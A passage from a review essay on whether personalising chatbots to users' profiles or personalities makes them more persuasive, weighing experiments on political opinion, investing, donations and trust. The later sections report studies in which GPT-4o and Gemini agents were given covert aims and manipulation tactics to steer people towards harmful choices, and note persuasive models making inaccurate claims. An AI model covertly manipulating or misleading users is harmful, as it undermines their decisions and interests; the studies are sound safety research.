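- **In training:** the researchers trained models further on successful conversations, about half of which included a profile. This had the rating, the explanation and nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue to the person.
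- **In choosing replies:** a second model, called a reward model, learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and the reward model picked one, with the same full profile in a random half of cases.

Averaged over all three, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment, and other changes had larger effects.

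| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.50 |
| A conversation instead of a single message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| A reward model, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power for initial training | 1.59 |
| A reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
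| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the training a developer does after a model has learned from large amounts of text. The figure for computing power is the slope of a line fitted across models. It is less certain for commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways.

Most of the effective changes led the model to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so the whole profile had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

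Personalising the reward model added less than a point, even though it had tens of thousands of real conversations from which to learn which replies work on whom. This is some evidence against the explanation that results are weak because GPT-4 relies on stereotypes when it tailors, since a system that learned from real conversations should then have done better. However, the reward model could only choose among drafts the chatbot had written, so a system that used the same knowledge to write its own replies might gain more.

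The result also makes the earlier experiments look less contradictory. A benefit of 0.43 points lies inside Hackenburg and Margetts's confidence interval for single messages, and it is too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected. It may even be compatible with the debates. By a common rough conversion, the debates' odds ratio of 1.49 corresponds to 0.22 standard deviations, and the lower end of its confidence interval to about 0.01. If opinions in the British experiments had a standard deviation of around 20 points, 0.43 points would be about 0.02 standard deviations, which is inside that interval.

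The 0.43-point figure is an average over three experiments by a single team, all on British politics, and no pooled estimate across research teams exists to replace it. Only one of the studies that Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* had explicitly personalised the model's messages.

### When every conversation is personalised

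Some prominent experiments gave every persuasive chatbot a profile, so they cannot show whether the profile helped. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites as an example a 2024 study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Yazan and colleagues also describe a more instructive case, a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues on chatbot conversations with voters. In three experiments, the chatbots tailored their answers to people's stated political preferences, and an analysis afterwards ranked personalisation as the most effective persuasion strategy. A fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and Yazan and colleagues report that this group did not differ significantly from the group whose chatbot did.

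The ranking may have the same flaw as the strategy coefficients from the Persuasion for Good conversations. The chatbots may have personalised more with people who wrote openly about themselves and were easier to persuade anyway. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by deliberately varying personalisation. Its result does not rule out a small benefit, but it is a good reason to disregard the ranking.

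Simulations can also overstate the effect of personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which the responses of simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people's behaviour more environmentally friendly. Real participants who talked to a personalised chatbot showed no significant change compared with those who talked to an unpersonalised one.

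### An assistant that mentions your hobbies

People who ask a chatbot for everyday advice often have no opinion yet. Yazan and colleagues simulated this situation with an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks. The 407 British participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they repeated both the decision and the rating.

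For half of the participants, the assistant had information about their field of work or study and their hobbies. It told them it would base its explanations on their background and used analogies from it, but the arguments were the same for everyone. The researchers also varied the assistant's tone, which was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis in the warm version.

The neutral assistant without a profile was the most persuasive. References to the person's background reduced its effect on confidence by about 7 points (p = 0.033). With a warm assistant, the same references seem to have increased the effect by about 4 points. Averaged over the two tones, the profile made the assistant about 1.4 points less persuasive, which is small relative to the noise in these estimates.

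The reversal between tones may not replicate, because its p-value is 0.017 and the study had 80% power only for somewhat larger effects. It also concerns the assistant's tone as much as what it knew about people. People's decisions are more reliable evidence. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the versions, so the assistant was very influential even when it knew nothing about them.

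Yazan and colleagues were unusually open about the personalisation. They told participants in the personalised groups beforehand that the assistant would use their details, and the assistant then repeated this. Some participants may have seen it as a sales technique and resisted. The analogies also added about 21 words to each answer but no information about flood barriers. Using the profile to choose arguments, without announcing it, might have worked better. Participants also filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, but the researchers used the scores only as control variables.

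### How persuasive models are without a profile

To be useful, a profile has to make a chatbot more persuasive than a generic one, and generic chatbots have become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people in four preregistered experiments for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The first three concerned British policy, and the models had instructions to persuade by providing information.

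The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models' lead was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. One general approach therefore persuaded almost every kind of recipient better than people did, although this doesn't show that the same arguments were best for all of them.

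To find out why the models were more persuasive than the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the models' replies. Normally, a model replied at once with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the models had to write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. That figure is based on only 13 group averages, so it is weaker evidence about individual conversations.

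The fourth experiment is also good evidence for premise 5 as it applies to AI persuasion in general. The models and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the same charity as in Persuasion for Good. People who talked to AI gave an average of 21 pence more than those who had a conversation about something else, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The AI used one strategy with everyone, explaining in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

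The effects faded. The researchers asked participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. None of the experiments with profiles described above compares how long the effects of tailored and generic arguments last.

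### What the model learns from the conversation

A chatbot without a profile still gets information about a person from their replies. If someone writes that they oppose a new railway because it would run past their house, the model can answer that objection without knowing their age or party. The comparison is therefore between a model that has a profile and the replies and one that has only the replies, so the profile can help only if it contains something the person would not have said anyway.

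This could be part of the reason profiles add so little in long conversations, but not all of it, because they also failed to help in the single messages, where the model had no replies to learn from.

It is also unclear how much models gain from adapting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were about three points more persuasive than single messages. That is probably an upper limit on the gain from adapting, because conversations also contain more text and more claims. The slowed-down models had almost as many turns as the others (6.4 on average, compared with 6.5), and so about as many chances to respond to the person, yet they were 4.2 points less persuasive. Their short replies also left less room for adapting, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of adapting from the effect of more text and claims.

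Two prompts in the British experiments encouraged the model to adapt to its audience. One told it to draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing, and the other told it to appeal to the audience's moral values. Both did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Conversations lasted about seven turns, so asking questions first left fewer turns for arguments, and what the model learned from the answers apparently did not make up for that.

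Human persuaders did no better when they adapted either. In the experiments with expert persuaders, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so they may have kept the more personal approaches for difficult cases.

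Adaptation may matter so little partly because a model can cover many arguments instead of choosing among them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one of several possible explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Suppose, for example, that there are 20 arguments for a policy and a given person would find two of them convincing. A message with one argument chosen at random has a 10% chance of including either. A profile that doubles that chance to 20% is very valuable. But a conversation that covers 12 of the 20 arguments at random already has an 85% chance of including at least one of the two (1 − 8/20 × 7/19), so a profile can add at most 15 percentage points.

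The example fits the results from the debates, where GPT-4 wrote one or two sentences at a time and personal facts seemed to help, and from the long British conversations, where they hardly did. It fits the single messages less well, because 200 words leave room for only a few arguments, so a profile should have helped there too. Perhaps GPT-4 picked the wrong arguments. An experiment could test the idea by varying both the profile and the number of arguments the model may use. To isolate the effect of adapting to the person's replies, it could also hide those replies from some models while keeping the number of claims the same.

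### Whether the profile is worth having

The benefit of tailoring probably also depends on the topic. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, support for renewable energy was already very high and no message had much effect, so tailoring had little room to help. In the debates, personalised GPT-4 had a statistically significant advantage over humans on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not where they held strong ones. This doesn't establish that the advantage differs between topics, because the interval for strong opinions is wide, running from −15% to +216%.

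The most important gap is that none of the experiments described here compared a chatbot given Big Five or decision-style scores with the same chatbot without them. Salvi and colleagues think personality traits could produce stronger effects than the six facts they used, and Teeny and Matz made a similar argument about demographic targeting.

There is some reason to doubt that personality scores would do much better in political arguments. The British profiles included people's own explanations of their opinions, from which a model can learn what objection it has to answer. Knowing that someone is extraverted seems unlikely to be more useful than that in a discussion of tax policy. Personality may matter more when persuading people to book a holiday or give to charity, where they weigh feelings and tastes as well as facts, but the experiments with chatbots have hardly covered such cases.

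In conversations, premise 4 is well supported for profiles of political opinions and demographics, but the gain is about half a point on a 100-point scale. That gain is an average over eight kinds of prompt, some of them poor, not a comparison with the best generic chatbot. A persuader starting from a basic prompt would gain about five times as much by telling the model to use facts and evidence. Someone who already has the data, such as a company whose chatbot remembers past conversations, might still tailor its messages because doing so costs almost nothing. A campaign that has to buy profiles would probably do better to spend the money reaching more people.

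## Chatbots whose own manner matches the user's personality

A chatbot can also adapt to someone by changing how it talks. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends the same savings account to everyone, for the same reasons. With one customer it is chatty and uses exclamation marks, and with another it is brief and reserved, so it seems to have a different personality with each.

The usual reason for expecting a chatbot to be more persuasive when its manner matches the user's personality is the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which holds that people like those who resemble them. If people like and trust a chatbot that resembles them, they may follow its advice more often. As with tailoring arguments, matching the chatbot's manner is worthwhile only if the best manner differs between people.

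### Writing a personality into a prompt

Operators set a chatbot's manner in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. In their experiment on investment advice, Rahman and colleagues used rules that translate a low, medium or high score on each Big Five trait into features of the text, including reply length, punctuation, tone, hedging (words such as "perhaps") and signposting (announcing what comes next). For high extraversion, they prompted the model to be talkative and bold, and to add exclamation marks and emojis.

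Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, wrote prompts for eight charity chatbots, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The authoritative chatbots had to say "we" and ask no questions. The submissive ones had to say "I", sound apologetic and ask many questions. Some rules changed the chatbots' arguments as well as their manner, since the rational chatbots cited statistics, the emotional ones told personal stories, and the pessimistic ones could never mention hope.

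The same trait can look different from one study to another. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) found that GPT-4.1's replies averaged 90 words when prompted to be conscientious and 146 when prompted to be extraverted. But in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) counted a longer opening message as a sign of conscientiousness. Results for a "conscientious" chatbot in one experiment may therefore not apply to a "conscientious" chatbot in another.

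Researchers also need to check that the prompt gave the chatbot the intended personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had GPT-5 fill in a Big Five questionnaire. It scored 5.00 out of 5 for extraversion with the extraverted prompt and 1.27 with the introverted one. But the prompts contained keywords from the same questionnaire, so the scores mainly show that the model can repeat its instructions. In a better check, GPT-5 read 50 simulated conversations and identified the intended personality in 47.

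People may be less perceptive about a chatbot's manner. Genç and colleagues asked 193 people outside the main experiment to describe the chatbot they had just talked to. These participants correctly identified optimism or pessimism 89% of the time and rational or emotional reasoning 74% of the time, but authority only 59% of the time. When a chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than one in four recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident.

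Rahman and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot's style seemed similar to their own and tailored to them. The average rating was 5.23 out of 7 with matching and 4.72 without it, so people noticed a difference, but a small one. Ju and Aral measured the agents' text and found that high and low versions of a trait differed by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. With differences that small, a null result could mean that matching doesn't work or that users never saw a match.

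### Whether people prefer a chatbot like themselves

*Vibe Check* (2025) summarises research from before language models, which had mixed results. Nass and Lee found that people liked a computer more when its personality matched theirs. Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. A later test of a text-based health assistant found no significant benefit from matching its Big Five profile to the user's.

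Ruijten (2021), in *The similarity-attraction paradigm in persuasive technology*, tested persuasion as well as liking. People ranked restaurants online and received automated messages in either a dominant or a submissive style. Ruijten expected dominant people to be persuaded more by the dominant system. Both dominant and submissive people preferred the system that matched their personality, but matching did not make either system more persuasive.

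Eder and colleagues ran the most direct test with a modern chatbot. They measured the extraversion of 1,000 British adults, who then talked with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot an extraverted or introverted manner and a position for or against the topic. They preregistered the prediction that people would rate the chatbot more highly and change their opinions more when its personality matched their own.

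Neither part of the prediction held. People rated the extraverted chatbot about the same whatever their own personality. Introverts rated the introverted chatbot lower than extraverts did on competence (p = 0.038), trust (p = 0.004) and satisfaction (p < 0.001). Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation going when the chatbot is reserved too. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, which was the opposite of what they had predicted.

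For a designer, this resembles the case in which the same argument works best for both groups. The extraverted chatbot seemed warmer on average (3.42 against 3.03 on a five-point scale), and introverts had no reason to prefer the other one, so the extraverted chatbot would be a sensible choice for everyone.

Opinions moved by 0.198 points towards the extraverted chatbot's position and by 0.200 points towards the introverted one's. The user's extraversion made no significant difference. Eder and colleagues planned the sample to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one that profiles produced in the British political conversations.

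### Matching the manner or the argument

Rahman and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner and its arguments separately. In their preregistered experiment, 240 Americans with stock market experience ranked three anonymised drug companies as investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. All three companies were reasonable choices, so participants were neither right nor wrong to change their minds.

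For a random half of participants, the model matched its manner to their Big Five scores (style-based personalisation). For another random half, drawn independently of the first, it related its arguments to their job, income, household, values and other circumstances (context-based personalisation). Everyone saw the same evidence about the companies. Movement towards the model's ranking is the reduction in the total number of places by which the participant's ranking differed from it, which could be at most four.

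| Outcome | Manner not matched | Manner matched | Argument not tailored | Argument tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the model's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |

Matching the chatbot's manner to the user's personality had no detectable effect on how far people moved towards the model's ranking. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.43 to 0.37 places, which excludes an effect as large as the 0.50 places that tailoring the argument added. More people changed their ranking when the manner matched (p = 0.044), but this result was not significant after a Holm correction. Even if the effect is real, the extra changes were not towards the model's recommendation, so they would be of little use to a persuader.

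Tailoring the argument had clearer effects, which remained significant after the correction. Personal circumstances may matter more when choosing an investment than when judging a national policy, which could explain why a profile helped here but added so little in political conversations. However, participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and tailoring did not move those ratings towards the model's recommendation.

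Comparing matched manner with tailored arguments isn't entirely fair, because people noticed the tailored arguments much more. The unmatched chatbot also spoke in a deliberately flat tone, so if the matched one had been more persuasive, people might just have preferred a livelier chatbot. A better test would include a chatbot whose manner matched someone else's personality, and another that used the single manner that works best across all users.

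### Trust in a search assistant

Abukar and colleagues studied trust rather than persuasion. Each of the 26 participants, mostly young men in computing, used an extraverted, a conscientious and a neutral assistant. They planned a trip with one, chose a phone with another, and checked claims about a detox diet with the third. The researchers gave the assistants neutral names and varied the order and which assistant was used for which task.

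People who were more extraverted relative to their conscientiousness tended to trust the extraverted assistant more than the conscientious one and were more willing to rely on it (p = 0.019). This is some evidence for similarity-attraction, but the sample was very small. The estimated partial correlation is about 0.47, and a correlation below about 0.40 would not have been significant, so the true figure is probably lower. Matching had no significant effect on an overall rating of the conversation (p = 0.098).

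The best assistant also seemed to depend on the task. Participants trusted the extraverted one most for travel, the neutral one for shopping and the conscientious one for health (p = 0.037 for the interaction). Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in advertisements, where readers preferred a style that suited the topic. If this pattern holds for assistants, an operator could choose a style for each task without measuring anyone's personality. Participants also liked the idea of choosing the style themselves, rating it 6.19 out of 7.

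### Work with a matched agent

Ju and Aral randomly paired 1,258 Americans with GPT-4o agents, setting each agent independently to high or low on all five traits. Each pair spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and 1,168 other people rated the advertisements' quality.

Crossing five human traits with five agent traits gives 25 pairings for each outcome. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the largest effect on overall quality was for extraverted people paired with conscientious agents. Extraverts wrote better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people did so with conscientious agents. But some pairings of different traits also helped, and Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference explains the pattern. They acknowledge that the pairings were "not fully predictable" beforehand, which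 is a problem for premise 3.

The largest effect is reported as a reduction in quality of 0.39 standard deviations, but this number is an interaction. A conscientious agent's effect on quality is that much lower for someone with the highest possible extraversion score than for someone with the lowest. Most people's scores are much closer together, so choosing their agents by extraversion would matter less.

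The results may also be less certain than they look. Each rater judged 40 advertisements, giving about 47,000 ratings, or 37 for each person who made advertisements. Ju and Aral describe a model that treats each rating as an observation, and they don't mention grouping ratings by the person who made the advertisement. If ratings of one person's advertisements correlate at 0.1, standard errors that account for this would be about twice as large (√(1 + 36 × 0.1) = 2.1). Each participant reported the quality of teamwork in a single survey, and none of the 25 pairings was significant for this measure after correction. Ju and Aral attribute this to small effects and too few participants.

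They also ran some of the advertisements on the social network X, where ads with text one standard deviation better got 7.0% more clicks. They multiply this by 0.39 to estimate that pairing could change the click rate by about 2.7%. This assumes that the link between text quality and clicks is causal and applies to differences due to pairing. They tested the link between pairing and clicks directly in a preregistered model, but report the results only in an appendix. They also do not compare personalised agents with the best single agent for everyone, as premise 4 requires. On average, extraverted agents improved the text and conscientious agents made it worse, so an extraverted, less conscientious agent would be a good candidate for that single agent.

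Ju and Aral disclose a commercial interest in the method, having founded Pairium, a company that sells AI personalisation services. The press release, MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), emphasises the beneficial pairings, although the three largest effects in the paper were harmful. The release also attributes a saving of about 30 cents per click to better text, whereas the paper links that saving to better images.

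### How many pairings each study tested

| Study | Matches between user and chatbot | Correction for multiple tests | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | 1 trait, on six outcomes | None described | Yes, including the direction |
| Rahman and colleagues | 5 traits combined into one on/off comparison | Holm | Yes |
| Genç and colleagues | None, as they did not measure users' Big Five traits | Bonferroni, for comparisons between pairs of chatbots | Yes |
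| Abukar and colleagues | 1 contrast between two traits | Holm for users' traits alone, none described for matching | Not mentioned |
| Ju and Aral | 25 for each outcome | Benjamini–Hochberg | Yes |

Combining all five traits, as Rahman and colleagues did, avoids multiple tests but could hide a benefit from matching one trait if matching another does harm. Testing 25 pairings separately can reveal such differences, but it needs a much larger sample and prompts that noticeably change the agent's behaviour.

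Extraversion is the only trait that several of these studies tested separately, and their results conflict on whether similarity helps. The tasks, prompts and outcomes all differed, so each result could hold in its own setting, but together they don't show which to expect in a new product.

### When models play both sides

Simulations can test many more pairings because they don't require recruiting people. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), language models with assigned personas debated moral dilemmas, and those with liberal or open personas tended to win more often. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a recommendation system that used six persuasion strategies on simulated users with different Big Five traits. Simulated extraverts responded well to social proof (evidence that other people like something), and only simulated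 conscientious users favoured logical and credibility appeals.

Because the researchers choose the personas, such a correlation can show how a prompt changes a model's behaviour, but not how a person with that trait would respond. A model playing a conscientious user may respond more to logic only because that fits the stereotype, which is also the problem with the simulated readers of fact-checks. In the study by Lukin and colleagues, real conscientious people were more convinced by emotional arguments.

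Running more simulations doesn't solve this problem, because even ten thousand debates between two models give a precise estimate only of how those models behave, not of how people do. The simulated user also has no money to lose and no opinion that lasts beyond the conversation. Simulations are useful for choosing which pairings to test on people and for finding prompts that fail to change a chatbot's manner.

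### Being liked and being followed

None of these experiments has shown that matching a chatbot's manner to the user changes people's decisions by making them like or trust the chatbot more. In several, the chatbot people rated more highly was not the more persuasive one. Ruijten's dominant system was more persuasive than the submissive one, although people liked it less.

The charity experiment by Genç and colleagues illustrates why trust can be a misleading guide to how well a chatbot persuades. Each of the 360 participants talked for three minutes to one of the eight chatbots, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity, and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. Donations did not differ significantly between the chatbots (p = 0.07). The pessimistic ones raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, at the edge of significance (p = 0.05), even though participants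 found them less trustworthy and less competent and felt worse after talking to them.

However, participants who trusted the chatbot more also gave more. Each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If these links were causal and nothing else mattered, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person, but they raised at least as much. The links may instead arise because people who care about wildlife both give more and think better of a chatbot that asks on its behalf. Participants also rated the chatbot after deciding what to give, so some may have justified a generous gift by reporting more trust.

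Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave to the pessimistic chatbots to relieve a bad mood. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their finding that people who felt better tended to give more. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects feelings and perceptions, but not that those feelings and perceptions changed the donations.

Eder and colleagues found a similar gap when they varied the chatbot's opinion. People rated a chatbot that shared their view as more trustworthy and more persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed with them. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact. Someone whose first answer happened to be unusually critical will tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like movement towards a chatbot that argued in favour. The study had no group without a persuasive chatbot,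 so it could not show how large this effect was. Still, ratings of persuasiveness were a poor guide to how much people's opinions changed.

People can also change their decisions without trusting a chatbot more. The tailored arguments in the investment experiment led more people to change their rankings, and those people felt more influenced, but they did not rate the model as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. A company that monitors only users' ratings could therefore miss a change that makes its chatbot more persuasive.

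Trust may matter more over a longer period. The chatbot conversations in these experiments lasted no more than 40 minutes, but someone who enjoys talking to an assistant may come back every day and ask it about more important decisions. Rahman and colleagues therefore suggest studying matched manner over repeated conversations. Such a study would need to record how often people return and what they decide, as well as how much they like the chatbot.

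## What has been shown about personalised manipulation

An assistant that people consult every day could use what it learns about them against their interests. A shop could have its chatbot recommend the most profitable product and give each customer the argument they find hardest to resist. The fear of personalised manipulation combines three claims that need different evidence: that chatbots can manipulate people at all, that they can do it better when they know someone's personality, and that this happens to large numbers of people outside the laboratory.

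### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some researchers reserve "persuasion" for influence through reasons, while others also use it for manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the broader meaning and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's ability to decide for themselves. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about health and shame the client about their body in the same conversation.

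Tailoring to personality is harder to judge when every statement is true. Suppose a chatbot sells home insurance in a town where burglars break into one home in 50 each year. It tells calm customers about the low price and anxious customers about the burglaries, because its records show that anxious people buy more after hearing about them. The burglary rate is accurate and is a good reason to buy insurance.

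The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys philosophers' accounts of manipulation, which lead to different answers. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. By that definition, the chatbot is probably manipulating the anxious customer, who can see the argument but not why the chatbot chose it for her. But the definition would also cover much ordinary salesmanship, and it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which most people call manipulative even though they are obvious.

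Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that an emotion can be faulty, much as a belief can be false, if it doesn't fit the situation. A warning about burglary may leave a customer who had never thought about it reasonably concerned. The same warning may make another customer, who already lies awake listening for noises, far more frightened than a 2% risk justifies. On Noggle's view, a persuader who intends that is manipulating her. Appealing to fear is not always wrong, though. Graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new.

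Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever works without regard to whether it gives the other person a good reason. This account fits automated persuasion especially well, because a system that picks arguments only by their predicted success is careless in this sense, even if all its arguments are true.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as covert influence that serves a hidden aim, often by exploiting a person's biases or emotional vulnerabilities. This definition is easier to apply in an experiment. Under it, the insurance chatbot's role matters a great deal. If the chatbot openly works for the insurer, customers know its aim and can allow for it, but if it poses as an independent adviser while earning a commission, the same true sentence becomes part of a manipulation.

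Researchers could also test for the excessive fear that worries Noggle by asking customers to estimate their risk of burglary before and after the conversation. An honest argument should bring the estimates of both anxious and calm customers closer to one in 50.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim could lead people to make worse decisions. Each of their 233 participants made three hypothetical decisions. Some participants made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others made emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that cost more than the budget allowed. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

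The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table gives the share of decisions in which people's preferences shifted to a harmful option or towards the good one.

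| Decisions | Agent | Harmful shift | Beneficial shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

For the financial results, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral agent, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the agent with a hidden aim. The table uses the figures from the detailed results, which are probably correct because only they add up to 100% with the shares of people who didn't change their minds. The hidden aim has a large effect with either set of figures.

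That effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The significance tests treat each person's three decisions as if they came from three different people, which overstates the precision. But even if everyone had made the same choice all three times, the test statistic for the financial decisions would fall from 5.1 to 2.9 (5.09/√3), which is still significant.

The term "harmful shift" can overstate the change, because it includes people who moved from one harmful option to another. The ratings are more informative. In the financial decisions, the neutral agent raised the good option's average rating by 1.0 point on a ten-point scale, while the agent with a hidden aim lowered it by 0.6. In the emotional decisions, the agent with a hidden aim lowered the good option's rating by only 0.2 points, but raised the rating of the harmful option it was promoting by 1.4.

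Few participants seemed to realise that their agent had a hidden aim. Of those who made financial decisions, 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive after talking to such an agent, and 29% did so when the agent also had the list of tactics. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Most people in every group called their agent helpful.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can manipulate people in an experiment. It is weaker evidence about real purchases, because participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary user and had none of their own money at stake. A real customer might also look up the product or ask a friend.

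### What the experiment leaves open about personality

All three agents, including the neutral one, had the participant's Big Five scores. The two manipulative agents were also supposed to consider weaknesses associated with those traits. The difference between the neutral and manipulative agents therefore combines the effects of the hidden aim and the use of personality, which the experiment cannot separate. Sabour and colleagues provided the scores because they assumed personalisation would make the agents more effective, but the experiment did not test that assumption.

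To test that assumption, the experiment would need a manipulative agent without the scores, and preferably another with someone else's scores. It would also need many more people than the 38 who made financial decisions with Sabour and colleagues' agent that had only a hidden aim. If knowing a person's traits raised the rate of harmful shifts from 61% to 71%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 350 people in each group, each making one decision.

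The list of tactics made no clear difference. Harmful shifts were slightly less common with it, but the 95% confidence interval for the financial decisions runs from about 15 points fewer to 11 points more, so the list could still have made the agent usefully more effective at manipulation. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the tactics increased the agent's influence on financial decisions, because ratings given with the tactics differed more from those in the neutral group. But when the two manipulative agents were compared directly, neither the rating of the good option (p = 0.23) nor that of the promoted one (p = 0.86) differed significantly.

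The researchers also looked at who was most susceptible. They report that in the financial decisions, harmful shifts were more common among people with low self-esteem (p = 0.03), unemployed people (p = 0.08) and people who trusted AI more (p = 0.09). In the emotional decisions, the more susceptible may have included people whose commitments are more emotional (p = 0.08), and harmful shifts seemed to become more common as people worked through the scenarios (p = 0.06). People who felt more bound by social norms did better (p = 0.008).

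Most of these results are not significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. Excluding the type of agent, the statistical model had 27 predictors for each of the two kinds of decision, or 54 in all. Two were significant, while chance alone would produce an average of 2.7 at the 0.05 level. Neither was a Big Five trait. The lowest p-value among those traits was 0.12, for extraversion.

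These are main effects across all three agents, so even a very small p-value would not have shown who is easy to manipulate. People with low self-esteem may have chosen worse after talking to the neutral agent too. The model doesn't include the interactions between people's characteristics and agent type needed to settle this.

### More manipulation, but not reliably more influence

The largest recent evaluation of manipulation, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, and others read a set of cards that also favoured one side.

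The model always had a covert goal. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics with about half of the people who talked to it. With the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight signs of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one sign in 30.3% of replies when the first model had been instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had not.

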